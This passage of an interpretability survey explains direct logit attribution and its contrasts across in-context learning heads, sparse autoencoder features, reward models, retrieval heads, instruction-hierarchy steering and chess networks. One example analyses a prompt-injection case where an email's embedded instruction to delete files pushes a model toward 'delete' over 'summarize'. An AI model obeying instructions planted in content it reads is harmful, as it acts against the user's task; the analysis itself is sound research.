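where d is the average of u_right − u_wrong over all the wrong labels, and c_L is the part of c that lies in the space spanned by the labels' unembedding vectors. Heads with a high score are *task-learning heads*. Heads with a large ‖c_L‖, whichever label they favour, are *task-recognition heads*.

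Removing the top 3% of task-recognition heads cut the share of answers that were labels, right or wrong, from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of task-learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but reduced that share by only about 10%, so the model usually still gave a label, but more often the wrong one. When Yang and colleagues picked heads by their raw contribution to the right label, removing them did not reduce the model to guessing among the labels. Those heads overlapped strongly with the task-recognition heads, so they were mostly heads that raise every label's logit.

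This is good evidence against the raw score, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the contrast. Because d lies in the labels' space, the score equals ‖d‖ times the cosine of the angle between c_L and d. It doesn't depend on the length of c_L, so a head that writes ten times as much in the same direction gets the same score. The comparison with raw contributions therefore both adds the contrast and removes the effect of length. For the same reason, the scores don't add up to a logit difference.

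### One divisor for every term

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* still uses the sum of direct contributions. Its prompts have two labels, often meaningless ones such as "foo" and "bar". In one prompt, "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" is labelled "bar", "A gorgeous evening with old friends" is labelled "foo", and the query is "I would not go back to that place". The answer is "bar", which can be inferred only from the examples. The study covers Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, all without chat training, and reports direct contributions for Qwen and SmolLM3.

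Let e be the embedding, aᵢ the writes of the heads and mⱼ the writes of the MLP layers. With w = g ⊙ (u_y − u_y′) as before, the difference between labels y and y′ is

logit(y) − logit(y′) = (w · e + Σᵢ w · aᵢ + Σⱼ w · mⱼ) / s

The same s divides every term because the model adds up all the writes first and normalises only the total.

Since s varies between prompts, it affects any comparison between them. If a component writes c on one prompt and c′ on another, where the scale is s′, its contribution changes by

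w · c′ / s′ − w · c / s = w · (c′ − c) / s′ + w · c × (1/s′ − 1/s)

The last term comes only from the change in scale. If s is 10% larger on the second prompt, the contribution of an unchanged write drops from 0.20 to 0.18.

As a check, the study compared the sum with the difference the model produced. The average discrepancy was 0.045 in Qwen and 0.048 in SmolLM3, probably from rounding, since the models ran at 16-bit precision. This is small compared with the total, but less so compared with the contribution of a single head, which is at most 0.2 in Qwen.

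### How many heads carry the swing

On prompts with twelve examples, six per label, Qwen's logit for the right label was on average 0.68 above its logit for the wrong label, which makes the right label about twice as likely as the wrong one. The study then replaced the query with a sentence of the other class and kept the same examples. The difference between the same two labels, taken in the same order, fell by 1.33, to about −0.65. This change is the *swing*, and a component's *direct swing* is the change in its own contribution to the difference.

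| Components in Qwen | Contribution, original query | Direct swing |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in layers 30–35 | +0.66 | −1.12 |
| Heads in layers 21–29 | +0.14 | −0.36 |
| Late MLP layers | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| Remainder | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Total | +0.68 | −1.33 |

The swing contrasts both outputs and inputs, as path patching does on the name task, so a head's fixed preference for one label largely cancels out.

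In Qwen, 14 of the 1,152 heads produce half of the direct swing, and 46 heads (4%) produce 80% of it. In SmolLM3, eight of the 576 heads produce half of the swing, and 45 heads (8%) produce 80%. That is a small fraction of the heads in each model, but still far more than the three name movers in GPT-2 small.

The study explains the spread by the limit on what one head can write. Each head contributes at most 0.2 in either direction, so it can change the difference by at most 0.4, and a swing of 1.33 needs at least four heads. The study also predicted that removing the seven heads with the largest direct effects in the last six layers would lower the difference by 0.3 to 0.5. The difference fell by 0.16, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.56 to a rise of 0.24. The study counts this as weak support, though other components may have made up for some of the loss.

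### Components that push the other way

The late MLP layers work against the right label on the original prompt and against the swing when the query changes. The study describes them as favouring the label seen most often. But both prompts contain the same examples, with each label appearing six times, so a preference based only on counts would not change with the query and cannot fully explain the +0.25 in the table. The MLP layers must also respond to the query or to what the heads have written about it.

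Another experiment supports this. Two heads, 22.10 and 23.26, write a representation of the query's class. Replacing only these heads' outputs with those from the prompt with the other query reduced the difference by 0.53. When the late MLP layers were also held at their original outputs, the difference fell by 0.66, so these layers had been counteracting part of the change.

The study also identifies 24 heads with the opposite sign, which it calls *brakes*. They write against the label the model saw most recently and resemble the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Removing them raised the average difference by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for random heads from the same layers, and left the model favouring whichever label came last. If the right label comes last about half the time, a correction for order alone would help on some prompts and hurt on others, so the large average rise suggests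 that the brakes also suppress copying more generally.

Ranking heads one at a time can miss such a group. In the study, removing any single head from Llama changed the difference by at most 0.12, but removing the 24 strongest brakes together raised it by 1.90.

### The last writer and the source

The study's interventions show where the answer comes from. At each label in the prompt, heads in the middle layers record the class of the preceding sentence. At the end of the prompt, heads called *readers* attend to the labels whose recorded class matches the query's and copy those labels into the residual stream. *Copiers* in the last six layers then use the readers' output to raise the correct label's logit.

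Direct attribution attributes most of the direct swing (84%) to the heads in layers 30–35, where the copiers are. The heads in layers 21–29, where the readers are, have a direct swing of −0.36, or 27% of the total. But when the study replaced these heads' outputs with those from the prompt with the other query and let the rest of the model respond, the difference fell by 1.10, or 83% of the swing. The 83% and the 84% are largely the same quantity, measured first at its source and then where it reaches the logits, so adding them would count it twice.

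Heads 22.10 and 23.26 are an even clearer case. Changing their outputs produced 40% of the swing. Only −0.01 remained once the study also held the late MLP layers fixed and prevented later heads from using the change to decide where to attend, so direct attribution would give these heads almost no credit.

The study measured the routes from the readers to the logits using prompts with six examples and rare words as labels. Changing one sentence to the other class lowered the difference by 1.80. Replacing only the outputs of twenty readers with those from the changed prompt lowered it by 1.08. The study then blocked the later routes one after another.

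| Change carried by the twenty readers | Difference | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Through heads in layers 30–35 | −0.27 | 25% |
| Through MLP layers 30–35 | −0.42 | 39% |
| Remaining | −0.39 | 36% |
| Total | −1.08 | 100% |

The study treats the remaining 36% as reaching the logits directly. In this experiment, the late MLP layers passed on the readers' change, but they opposed the swing on the twelve-example prompts. The two experiments used different prompts, so what these layers do seems to depend on the prompt.

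The routes also differ between models. In Llama, blocking the late layers did not reduce the readers' effect. Direct attribution should therefore match the intervention results more closely in Llama than in Qwen, although the study did not report Llama's direct contributions.

Experiments on the readers also show that limited output is not the only reason for using so many heads. Removing seventeen of the twenty readers lowered the difference by 0.89. Multiplying the outputs of the other three by four recovered only about half of this loss, and multiplying them by eight made things worse, so the seventeen must supply something that the three lack.

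### Labels that already mean something

With labels such as "animal" and "food", the logit difference mixes the influence of the examples with the influence of the words' meanings. The study separated the two by running every prompt again with the labels swapped, so that the examples supported the opposite pairing while the words kept their meanings. Half the sum of the two logit differences therefore measures the influence of the examples. Subtracting the second difference from the first and halving the result measures the influence of meaning.

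| Qwen3 model | Natural labels | Exchanged labels | From the examples | From word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

Both influences grow with model size, but the examples' influence grows faster. A researcher could not tell from a component's contribution to the natural-label difference alone which influence the component supports, however well they had chosen the rival.

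### Splitting a contribution into features

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, divide each component's contribution by meaning. They first break the unembedding vectors into shared directions, called *features*. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild vectors from a few directions each, finds these features and gives, for every token v,

u_v = μ + Σᵢ z_{v,i} dᵢ + r_v

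Here μ is the average unembedding vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, z_{v,i} is the amount of that feature in token v's unembedding vector, and r_v is the part of that vector the features don't reproduce. For Qwen3.5-2B, the dictionary has 65,536 features, and each token uses at most 256 of them. Features don't come with names, so researchers label each one by the tokens that use it most.

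Every token's vector contains μ exactly once, so it cancels in the difference between two tokens:

u_A − u_B = (μ − μ) + Σᵢ (z_{A,i} − z_{B,i}) dᵢ + (r_A − r_B)

For a single token's logit, μ would remain and add the shared term from the three-action example. Taking the dot product with a component's rescaled write c gives

c · (u_A − u_B) = Σᵢ (z_{A,i} − z_{B,i}) (c · dᵢ) + c · (r_A − r_B)

Each component now has one contribution per feature plus a remainder, and these add up to its ordinary contribution.

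He et al. apply this to the prompt "The source has not been checked yet. The appropriate next action is to". Qwen3.5-2B's logit for "verify" is 4.31 above its logit for "assume", which makes "verify" about 74 times as likely. The contributions of all the components add up to 4.35, which is 0.04 too high because of error in adding them up. The features account for 4.26 of this total, and the remaining 0.09 measures how well they reproduce the two unembedding vectors.

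The final layer contributes only +0.7 to the difference because larger effects within it mostly cancel. Features for verifying and checking contribute +3.5, while the other features and the remainder contribute about −2.8. Much of the negative part comes from features for "assume" and related verbs. The layer raises words for checking and words for assuming at the same time.

Features can also separate the meanings of one word. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit for "bug" is 20.37 higher than the logit for "insect", and the leading features concern software defects. However, the tokens whose unembedding vectors are closest to u_bug − u_insect are mostly spelling variants such as "Bug" and "bugs".

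In another prompt, the task is to summarise an email that contains an instruction to delete files. Although the prompt requires the model to follow the original task, "delete" scores 4.00 higher than "summarize". Several features for deletion together outweigh those for summaries and communication.

### How far to trust the features

The choice of rival affects how well the features reproduce a difference. The table compares each model's top token with different rivals, for five Qwen and Gemma models. It reports the absolute error divided by the size of the exact difference plus 0.5.

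| Top token compared with | Correct sign | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the vocabulary | 100% | 0.02 |
| Fifth-ranked token | 94% | 0.22 |
| Runner-up | 82% | 0.34 |

The runner-up is the hardest label to contrast with because the logit difference is usually small. In a separate test of 8,009 differences, the average absolute error stayed between 0.64 and 0.71 logits however large the difference was. An error of that size matters little for a difference of 10 but can reverse the sign of a difference of 0.5. The features are therefore least reliable for close decisions, where a runner-up contrast would otherwise be most informative.

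Individual features also depend on how the autoencoder is trained. He and colleagues retrained it on Qwen3.5-2B with different random seeds. A new dictionary recovered 72–75% of the related tokens shared by two others, but the directions often differed. Another dictionary could therefore split the final layer's +0.7 differently, perhaps with less cancellation than +3.5 against −2.8, and still give the same total.

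Features can overlap as well. He and colleagues removed one feature's direction at a time from the final vector and recalculated the logit difference. On Qwen3.5-2B, the difference typically changed by about 1.34 times the feature's contribution, because removing one direction also removed part of any feature that pointed partly the same way. On Ministral-3-8B, the factor was 0.96. Because the test changes only the final vector, it does not measure how later layers would respond to the removal.

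Researchers more often train sparse autoencoders on a model's internal activations, and those features pass through later layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, 2026) found that removing the same feature in different contexts rarely changed the logits in a consistent direction. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested whether the effect of removing a feature is predictable. Gradients, which take the later layers into account, predicted the correct sign for 91–97% of removals that had any effect. Linear probes, which use only how a feature's activity varies with the behaviour, predicted the correct sign for 17–35%.

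## Studies that keep the raw logit or compare something else

A logit difference shows how strongly a component favours one output over another, but not how it does so. A component scores +1 whether it raises the chosen output's logit by 1 or lowers the rival's by 1. Ortu and colleagues, for example, needed both logits to see that GPT-2's negative name movers work by suppression.

Some researchers keep the raw logit for this reason. Others compare something other than two outputs, either because they have no rival output or because they want to know which part of the input mattered.

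### A score for each option

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chooses between short-term and long-term options. In one prompt, the choices for what innovation should aim for are (A) "Products we can ship this quarter" and (B) "Technologies that matter in 20 years", and the model answers with a label. The study uses 1,000 such pairs, half of which don't explicitly mention time.

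Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the logit of each label separately. They argue that raw logits, unlike a logit difference, can show whether a component promotes or inhibits an option.

Their method is not direct logit attribution but *EAP-IG*, a gradient-based approximation to activation patching. It compares each prompt with a copy in which the two labels have changed places but the options' text has not. If z is a component's output on the original prompt, z′ its output on the copy and L_A the logit of label A, the component's score is

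s_A = (z − z′) · (average gradient of L_A with respect to z)

The average runs over a series of blends between the two prompts' embeddings. Because the gradient passes through all the later layers, the score estimates a total effect, not a direct one.

To control for a preference for one letter or for the first option, Rios-Sialer and colleagues also run every prompt with the options in reverse order, so that the long-term option comes first and has label A. With a star for the reversed order, the two final scores are

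short-term = ½ (s_A + s*_B)

long-term = ½ (s_B + s*_A)

They repeat this with seven pairs of labels, such as 1/2 and X/Y, and average the results. Before any averaging, they divide each score by ΔL, the change in that label's logit between the original prompt and the copy. They call ΔL a logit difference, although it compares the same label on two prompts rather than two labels on the same prompt.

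### How much of the shared term survives

Comparing with the copy removes part of the shared term. A component that writes the same vector on both prompts has z − z′ = 0, so its score is zero no matter how much it raises every logit.

The averaging removes nothing further. Suppose a component's output changes between the prompt and its copy, and the change raises both labels by 0.5 in either order. If we ignore the division by ΔL, the component gets 0.5 in both the short-term and long-term scores. A component whose change favours the letter A also gets the same amount in both. The averaging therefore makes these influences equal in the two scores, but only subtracting one score from the other would remove them.

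Raw logits were chosen because their sign separates promotion from inhibition, but dividing by ΔL removes that distinction. Swapping the labels usually moves their logits in opposite directions, say ΔL = 2 for A and −2 for B. The component that raises both labels by 0.5 then scores 0.25 for A and −0.25 for B, as if it promoted one and inhibited the other. A component that raises A by 0.5 and lowers B by 0.5 scores 0.25 for both. A positive score therefore means only that the component moved the logit in the same direction as the logit's overall change.

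Rios-Sialer and colleagues drop the roughly 2% of cases in which ΔL is close to zero, reasoning that the model barely distinguishes the two prompts or has no clear preference. That doesn't follow. If the original prompt raises the logits of both labels by 1, and also raises A by another 1 and lowers B by 1, then ΔL is 0 for B even though the gap between the labels has changed by 2.

The short-term scores peak in layer 24 and the long-term scores nearer layer 22, and the highest-scoring components for the two options overlap only partly. A logit difference could not produce these results, because the long-term map would be the short-term map with its signs reversed. But each label's logit is the average of the two labels' logits plus or minus half their difference, so anything the raw logits add must come from that average. The average includes both the arbitrary offset and any real tendency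 to favour the two labels over other words.

The broader finding doesn't depend on raw logits. Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran activation patching on 71 pairs of investment prompts and measured the logit difference between the options. Layer 24's attention again ranked first.

### Keeping the sign without the offset

A better way to separate promotion from suppression is to report a component's mean-centred contributions to both outputs, c · (uₐ − m) and c · (u_b − m). Mean-centring removes the arbitrary offset, and subtracting the second contribution from the first gives the usual contribution to the logit difference.

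The two heads in the three-action example show the benefit of this. The second row for each head uses the unembedding vectors after subtracting 4m, which leaves every probability unchanged.

| Head and measure | Forward | Right | Forward minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, raw | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| A, raw after subtracting 4m | 0.3 | −1.2 | 1.5 |
| A, mean-centred | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| A, log-probability | 0.71 | −0.79 | 1.5 |
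| B, raw | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| B, raw after subtracting 4m | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| B, mean-centred | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| B, log-probability | −0.45 | 0.55 | −1.0 |

Head A's raw contribution to "right" is positive in one version of the network and negative in an equivalent version, so its sign doesn't show how the head affects the choice. The mean-centred scores are the same in both versions. Head A raises "forward" and leaves "right" at the average, while head B lowers "forward" and raises "right" by equal amounts. Head B's raw scores happen to be reliable because its shared term is zero, but one can't know that without computing the shared term.

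However, "promotes" now means "raises relative to the average output". A head that only lowered the logit for left by 3 would have mean-centred scores of +1 for forward, +1 for right and −2 for left. After the softmax, it would have the same effect on the probabilities as a head that raised forward and right by 3 each, so no analysis of the probabilities could distinguish the two.

The log-probability rows show that slightly strengthening head A would make "right" less likely, although its mean-centred score for "right" is zero. When a network has only two outputs, the mean-centred scores are plus and minus half the difference, so reporting both adds no information.

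### Logit, log-probability or probability

Even without a rival token, a researcher has to choose which number to explain. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested how much this choice matters using OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, and 120 factual questions. For each token of the model's answers, Nguyen scored the prompt tokens three times, to explain the answer token's logit, its log-probability and its probability.

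| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

These differences are large for three numbers that describe the same prediction. They are about as large as the effect of another change Nguyen tried, stopping the model's own earlier answer tokens from receiving credit (0.63).

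The experiment concerns gradients on input tokens, not contributions from components, and only part of it applies to direct logit attribution. The disagreement between logit and log-probability should also appear there, since the log-probability direction differs from the raw logit direction in the same way.

The lowest correlation, between log-probability and probability, should not. For any input v,

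∂ p(a)/∂v = p(a) × ∂ log p(a)/∂v

so at any single point the two gradients rank the inputs identically. Nguyen used *Integrated Gradients*, which averages gradients along a path from blank embeddings to the real ones. The probability changes along the way, so the two versions give different weights to different parts of the path. Direct logit attribution uses no such path.

Some of the disagreement may also come from numerical error. Integrated Gradients scores should add up to the change in the model's output between the blank and the real input. In OLMoE they missed by a median of 47% even with 200 steps, mainly because the model sends tokens through different sub-networks at different points along the path. The rankings were still informative, since deleting tokens in order of their logit scores did more damage than deleting them in a random order for 91% of the answer tokens.

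*Layer-wise Target Propagation* describes a drawback of using a single logit as the target when scoring components. One test on the name task, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, restored components in order of their score and tracked the probability of the right name. The probability rose above 140% of its normal value after a tiny fraction of the components had been restored, then fell as components that suppress the answer were restored. The method scored 86.9 overall, slightly worse than the 92.9 from ranking attention heads by the size of their activations. The paper attributes this partly to approximation errors and partly to the single-logit target.

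The paper gives the negative name movers as an example of what the method misses, which is only partly right. A head that lowers the correct name's own logit gets a negative score and is easy to see. The method misses heads that help the correct name by lowering a competitor's logit, and finding those requires the competitor's logit as well. This is consistent with Rios-Sialer and colleagues' use of raw logits to find inhibition, since a raw logit can reveal the components that lower it.

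The omission seems to have mattered little for the strongest heads. Across 1,024 heads and 200 prompts, the method's scores correlated at 0.80 with activation patching results, and 14 heads ranked in the top twenty under both methods.

### Two responses to one prompt

Some networks have only one output. A *reward model* reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number for the response's quality, which developers use to train language models towards answers that people prefer. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, adapts direct logit attribution to such models. Instead of a table of unembedding vectors, there is one vector w, and the reward is

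r = w · x + b

where x is the final residual stream and b a constant. Each component's contribution is the dot product of its write with w.

With no second output there is nothing to subtract within a single run, but the reward alone is as arbitrary as a raw logit. Reward models learn from pairs of responses, and the standard training objective gives the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 as

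1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how responses compare, so the natural contrast is between the two responses. A component that writes c₁ for the first and c₂ for the second contributes w · (c₁ − c₂) to the difference in reward. Anything it adds to every response cancels, apart from a small remainder that arises because the final normalisation scales the two runs differently.

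Nadaf applied this to two 32-layer reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, on about 695 pairs of responses. In Skywork, the difference between the two responses typically reached half its final size only 90% of the way through the network. In both models, the last MLP layer was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of every 200 pairs. ArmoRM's figures are less direct, because the model combines 19 quality scores using weights that depend on the prompt, while the library by default takes a plain average of the scores.

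Nadaf's main finding is that the components' contributions did not predict their effects under activation patching. Nadaf took one pair of responses from each of three categories and replaced each component's output for the preferred response with its output for the other. The rank correlation between the sizes of the contributions and the patching effects averaged −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the three largest contributions came from the last three MLP layers (5.6, 1.9 and 0.9), but the largest patching effects came from the first two MLP layers (30.3 and 11.5).

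Three pairs per model are too few for a reliable correlation. The patching results also look strange, because an effect of 30 is far larger than the average reward difference of 6.4 between two responses in the helpfulness category. The first MLP layer's output depends heavily on the words at each position, so moving it into a different text probably disrupts the model's computation. Even so, the test illustrates that a well-chosen contrast does not correct the method's bias towards late components.

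### One passage against the rest of the text

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* keeps the raw logit of the right answer and contrasts positions in the prompt. In its tests, the model has to use one relevant fact, hidden in a text of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, to answer a question that it can't answer by matching words. In one example, a head has to read "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki", the name of the person the fact is about.

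For each head, the method, called LOCOS, splits the contribution to the answer's logit by source position, as in the earlier decomposition of a head's write. Let φⱼ be the contribution from position j, n the number of tokens in the relevant fact and N the number in the whole text. The score is

Σ φⱼ (over the fact) − n/(N − n) × Σ φⱼ (over the rest)

The factor scales the contribution from the rest of the text down to match the length of the fact. In a 1,000-token text with a ten-token fact, a head that adds 0.001 to the answer's logit from every position contributes 1.0 in total, but its score is 0.01 − (10/990) × 0.99 = 0. A head that adds 0.5 from the fact and nothing from elsewhere has a total contribution and a score of 0.5.

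The researchers then replaced the queries of the 50 highest-scoring heads with average ones, so that these heads could no longer direct their attention based on the prompt. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered the score for answer quality from 0.401 to 0.000. Doing the same to 50 heads chosen by an established method that looks for literal copying lowered it only to 0.292, and doing it to random heads barely changed it. The model still recalled facts from training and did arithmetic at its normal level, so it does not need the 50 highest-scoring heads for everything.

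Two controls tested which parts of the score matter. The first kept the contrast between positions but replaced contributions with attention weights. Removing the heads it selected left answer quality at 0.148 in Qwen3-8B and 0.346 in Qwen3-32B, where LOCOS left it at 0.077. In Gemma-3-27B, however, the attention weights picked out the more important heads. The second control removed the heads with the most negative scores, which also add a lot to the answer's logit but do so from the rest of the text. This had little effect, which is good evidence that the contrast between positions matters and that a large raw contribution is not enough.

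The contrast removes what a head adds from every position, but not what it adds to every output. A head that reads the fact and raises all names equally would score as high as one that raises only "Yuki". Telling them apart would require a second subtraction, using another name from the text for comparison. The scores are also more reliable for a group of heads than for single heads. In Qwen3-8B, only two of the ten highest-scoring heads were also in the top ten by activation patching.

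### The system's instruction against the user's

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* compares two parts of the prompt that make incompatible demands. For example, the developer's system prompt might ask for answers in English while the user asks for French. The model should obey the system prompt but often doesn't, and its most likely first token is then "Je".

The method, V-Steer, takes this most likely token as its target. For each head, it separately adds up the raw contributions to that token's logit from the system's instruction (φ_S) and from the user's (φ_U). If φ_U exceeds φ_S by more than a set margin, V-Steer multiplies the vectors that the head reads from the system's instruction by 3.5 and those from the user's by 0.25.

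On a benchmark of such conflicts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the system's instruction 6.8% of the time before the edit and 83.5% afterwards. Across three models and several prompt styles, compliance rose from below 18% to at least 70%. The table shows how much the choice of heads mattered for Llama.

| Heads edited | Followed the system's instruction | Repetitive output |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by contributions | 83.5% | 0.02% |
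| All | 83.9% | 0.29% |
| A random half | 58.6% | 0.35% |
| All except those selected | 5.4% | 0.38% |
| Selected by gradients | 83.8% | 0.02% |

The heads left out by the selection clearly don't help. But editing every head works equally well apart from occasional repetition, so the main benefit of selecting heads by attribution is better text quality. Selecting heads by gradients, which include effects through later layers, gave almost the same result, so direct contributions were sufficient here.

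As with LOCOS, the comparison keeps the shared term, so a head may qualify for editing because what it reads from the user's instruction raises every token's logit.

The raw target also makes the effect of an edit hard to predict. If the head's attention stays the same, the edit changes its contribution to "Je" by 2.5 φ_S − 0.75 φ_U. A head with φ_S = 0.8 and φ_U = 1.0 would qualify if the margin is small, yet the edit would raise its contribution to "Je" by 1.25. That would be harmful unless the head raised English words by at least as much. Checking this would require comparing "Je" with the first word of an English answer.

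## A chess network choosing a move

The networks so far had a fixed unembedding vector for each output. Maia-3, a transformer that imitates human chess players, instead computes a move's logit by multiplying two parts of its final state, so contributions to the logit come in pairs.

Litman, a researcher at the Salk Institute, investigated how the chess network Maia-3 finds one tactic in three posts on the forum LessWrong, the last two on 15 July and 17 August 2026. The posts use the logit lens and ablation, not direct logit attribution. They are still relevant to the choice of contrast, because Litman first explained an attention head by its effect on the chosen move, then had to change that explanation after measuring the head's effect on other moves.

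### A move as a pair of squares

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained Maia-3 on online blitz games to predict the move a human player made. The input has 64 tokens, one for each square of the board. Each token also includes the two players' ratings, so a user can choose how strong a player to imitate. The smallest of the network's three sizes, with 5 million parameters, predicts the human move 55.4% of the time, and the largest, with 79 million, does so 57.1% of the time.

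After the last block, one matrix turns the residual stream at each square into an origin vector f, and a second matrix turns it into a destination vector t. The logit for moving a piece from square o to square d is

logit(o → d) = f_o · t_d / √D

where D is the length of the vectors, 256 in the smallest network. This gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 logits, many of them for illegal moves. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board can become any of four pieces, so the network adds 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 logits for promotions, which makes 4,352 in all.

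### Contributions in pairs

Leave out any biases, freeze the final normalisation separately at each square, and absorb the division by √D into f. Let fᵢ be what component i's write at the origin square adds to f, and tⱼ what component j's write at the destination square adds to t. Then

f · t = (Σᵢ fᵢ) · (Σⱼ tⱼ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ · tⱼ

Each term comes from a pair of writes, one at each square. The smallest Maia-3 has 73 components (the embedding, 64 heads and eight MLP layers), so a single move's logit has 73² = 5,329 terms.

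This sum doesn't give each component a score of its own. One could ask how much the logit falls when component i's writes disappear from both squares and everything else stays the same:

f · t − (f − fᵢ) · (t − tᵢ) = fᵢ · t + f · tᵢ − fᵢ · tᵢ

But these losses don't add up to the logit, because fᵢ · tⱼ is counted in the losses for both i and j. Dividing each such term equally between its two components gives component i a score of ½(fᵢ · t + f · tᵢ), and these scores sum to the logit. The equal division is only a convention, though. If a head's write at the origin affects the logit only because an MLP layer writes a matching vector at the destination, removing either write removes the effect, and no calculation can show which of them deserves more credit.

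The same algebra applies inside an attention head. Its score for attending from one position to another, before the softmax, is a dot product of two vectors, the *query* and the *key*. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) broke such scores down into contributions from pairs of features in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, part of the score came from a constant on the query side paired with features for names on the key side, which suggests that the heads favour names in general. Kamath and colleagues note that explaining one position's score doesn't explain why a head attended there, because the positions compete with each other.

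### Two moves by the same piece

A comparison simplifies matters if both moves start from the same square, because they then share the origin vector f:

f · t₁ − f · t₂ = f · (t₁ − t₂) = Σⱼ f · (t₁ⱼ − t₂ⱼ)

With f fixed, the difference is linear in the destination writes, and each component again has a single contribution. The vector f now serves as a preference direction, but the network computes a new f for every position on the board.

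Fixing f leaves out how the network computed f. The same difference can also be split by the writes at the origin square, with the two destinations fixed, as Σᵢ fᵢ · (t₁ − t₂). Each of the two splits sums to the whole difference, so adding them together would count it twice.

For moves by two different pieces, neither vector is shared, and the difference needs an intermediate step:

f₁ · t₁ − f₂ · t₂ = f₁ · (t₁ − t₂) + (f₁ − f₂) · t₂

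The first part compares two destinations for the first piece, and the second part compares two pieces for the second destination. Splitting the difference through f₂ · t₁ instead gives the same total but different parts. The runner-up is therefore a less convenient contrast in chess than in a language model, because it often moves a different piece.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) simplified attention scores in a similar way. They kept the query fixed and compared a key that matched it in one feature with a key that did not, holding the other features constant. In small attention heads they trained on known features, this recovered the number of dimensions each feature occupied, if the head had enough dimensions to keep the features apart.

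There is also some evidence that two moves by the same piece share more of a network's computation than moves by different pieces. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose network also computes move logits from pairs of squares. They listed the 100 features with the most influence on each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two lists shared 7.05% of their combined features, but 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. In later layers, the influential features were increasingly located on the origin and destination squares.

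A component can matter a great deal to a move without helping the network choose it over another move by the same piece. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a knight can move either to a square where it attacks the king and queen or to one where it attacks nothing.

| Component | Knight's square | Fork square | Quiet square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Head A | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
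| Head B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Total | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |

The fork's logit is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, and the quiet move's is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. Of the nine pairs of writes, the four that don't involve head B add 6 to both moves. The pair of head B's two writes adds 1 to the fork and −1 to the quiet move. With f fixed at (3, 1), head B contributes (3, 1) · (0, 2) = 2 to the difference between the logits, and the embedding and head A contribute nothing.

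Suppose a rook move is also available. Its origin and destination vectors are both (2, 0) and come from the embedding alone. Its logit is 4.

| Network | Fork | Quiet knight move | Rook move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Without head A | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Without head B | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Removing head A lowers the fork's logit by 5 and makes the network play the rook move. Head A raises the logits of both knight moves equally, but an experimenter who measured only the fork might call it a fork detector. Mean-centring wouldn't fully correct this mistake. Removing head A lowers the average of the three logits by only 3.3, so the fork would still appear to lose 1.7. Head B separates the fork from the quiet move, even though removing it lowers the fork's logit by only 1.

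### The search for a fork detector

A knight fork is a knight move that attacks two valuable pieces at once. Litman studied forks of the king and queen, where the opponent has to deal with the attack on the king (a *check*) and so loses the queen. Litman collected 500 examples from human games, excluding moves that captured a piece and forks where the opponent could immediately take the knight. Litman used the smallest Maia-3 network, set to imitate very strong players rated 2,700.

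Litman first applied the logit lens at 18 depths and recorded where the fork's logit first rose above 2.5. In 92% of cases, this happened just after the attention layer of block 5, counting from zero. An attention layer is a plausible place for the rise because a fork depends on where the king and queen stand, and only attention can move that information between squares.

Litman then checked whether other moves crossed the threshold at the same point. For some of the comparisons, Litman removed part of the fork by deleting the queen or moving the king out of the knight's reach.

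| Move | Crossed after block 5's attention |
|---|---|
| Fork of king and queen | 92% |
| Check only | 70% |
| Attack on the queen only | 32% |
| Neither | 6% |
| Second-best move in the original position | 18% |

The figure for the second-best move suggested that block 5 was not simply where good moves emerge. The check-only moves supported this, since 70% of them crossed the threshold there even though only 34% were still the network's first choice.

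However, a fixed threshold makes the second-best move a weaker control than it seems. Its final logit is lower than the first choice's, so it may well cross 2.5 later, or not at all, even if both moves develop in the same way. The second-best move may also belong to another piece, so the comparison could not separate what is special about forks from what is special about knight moves.

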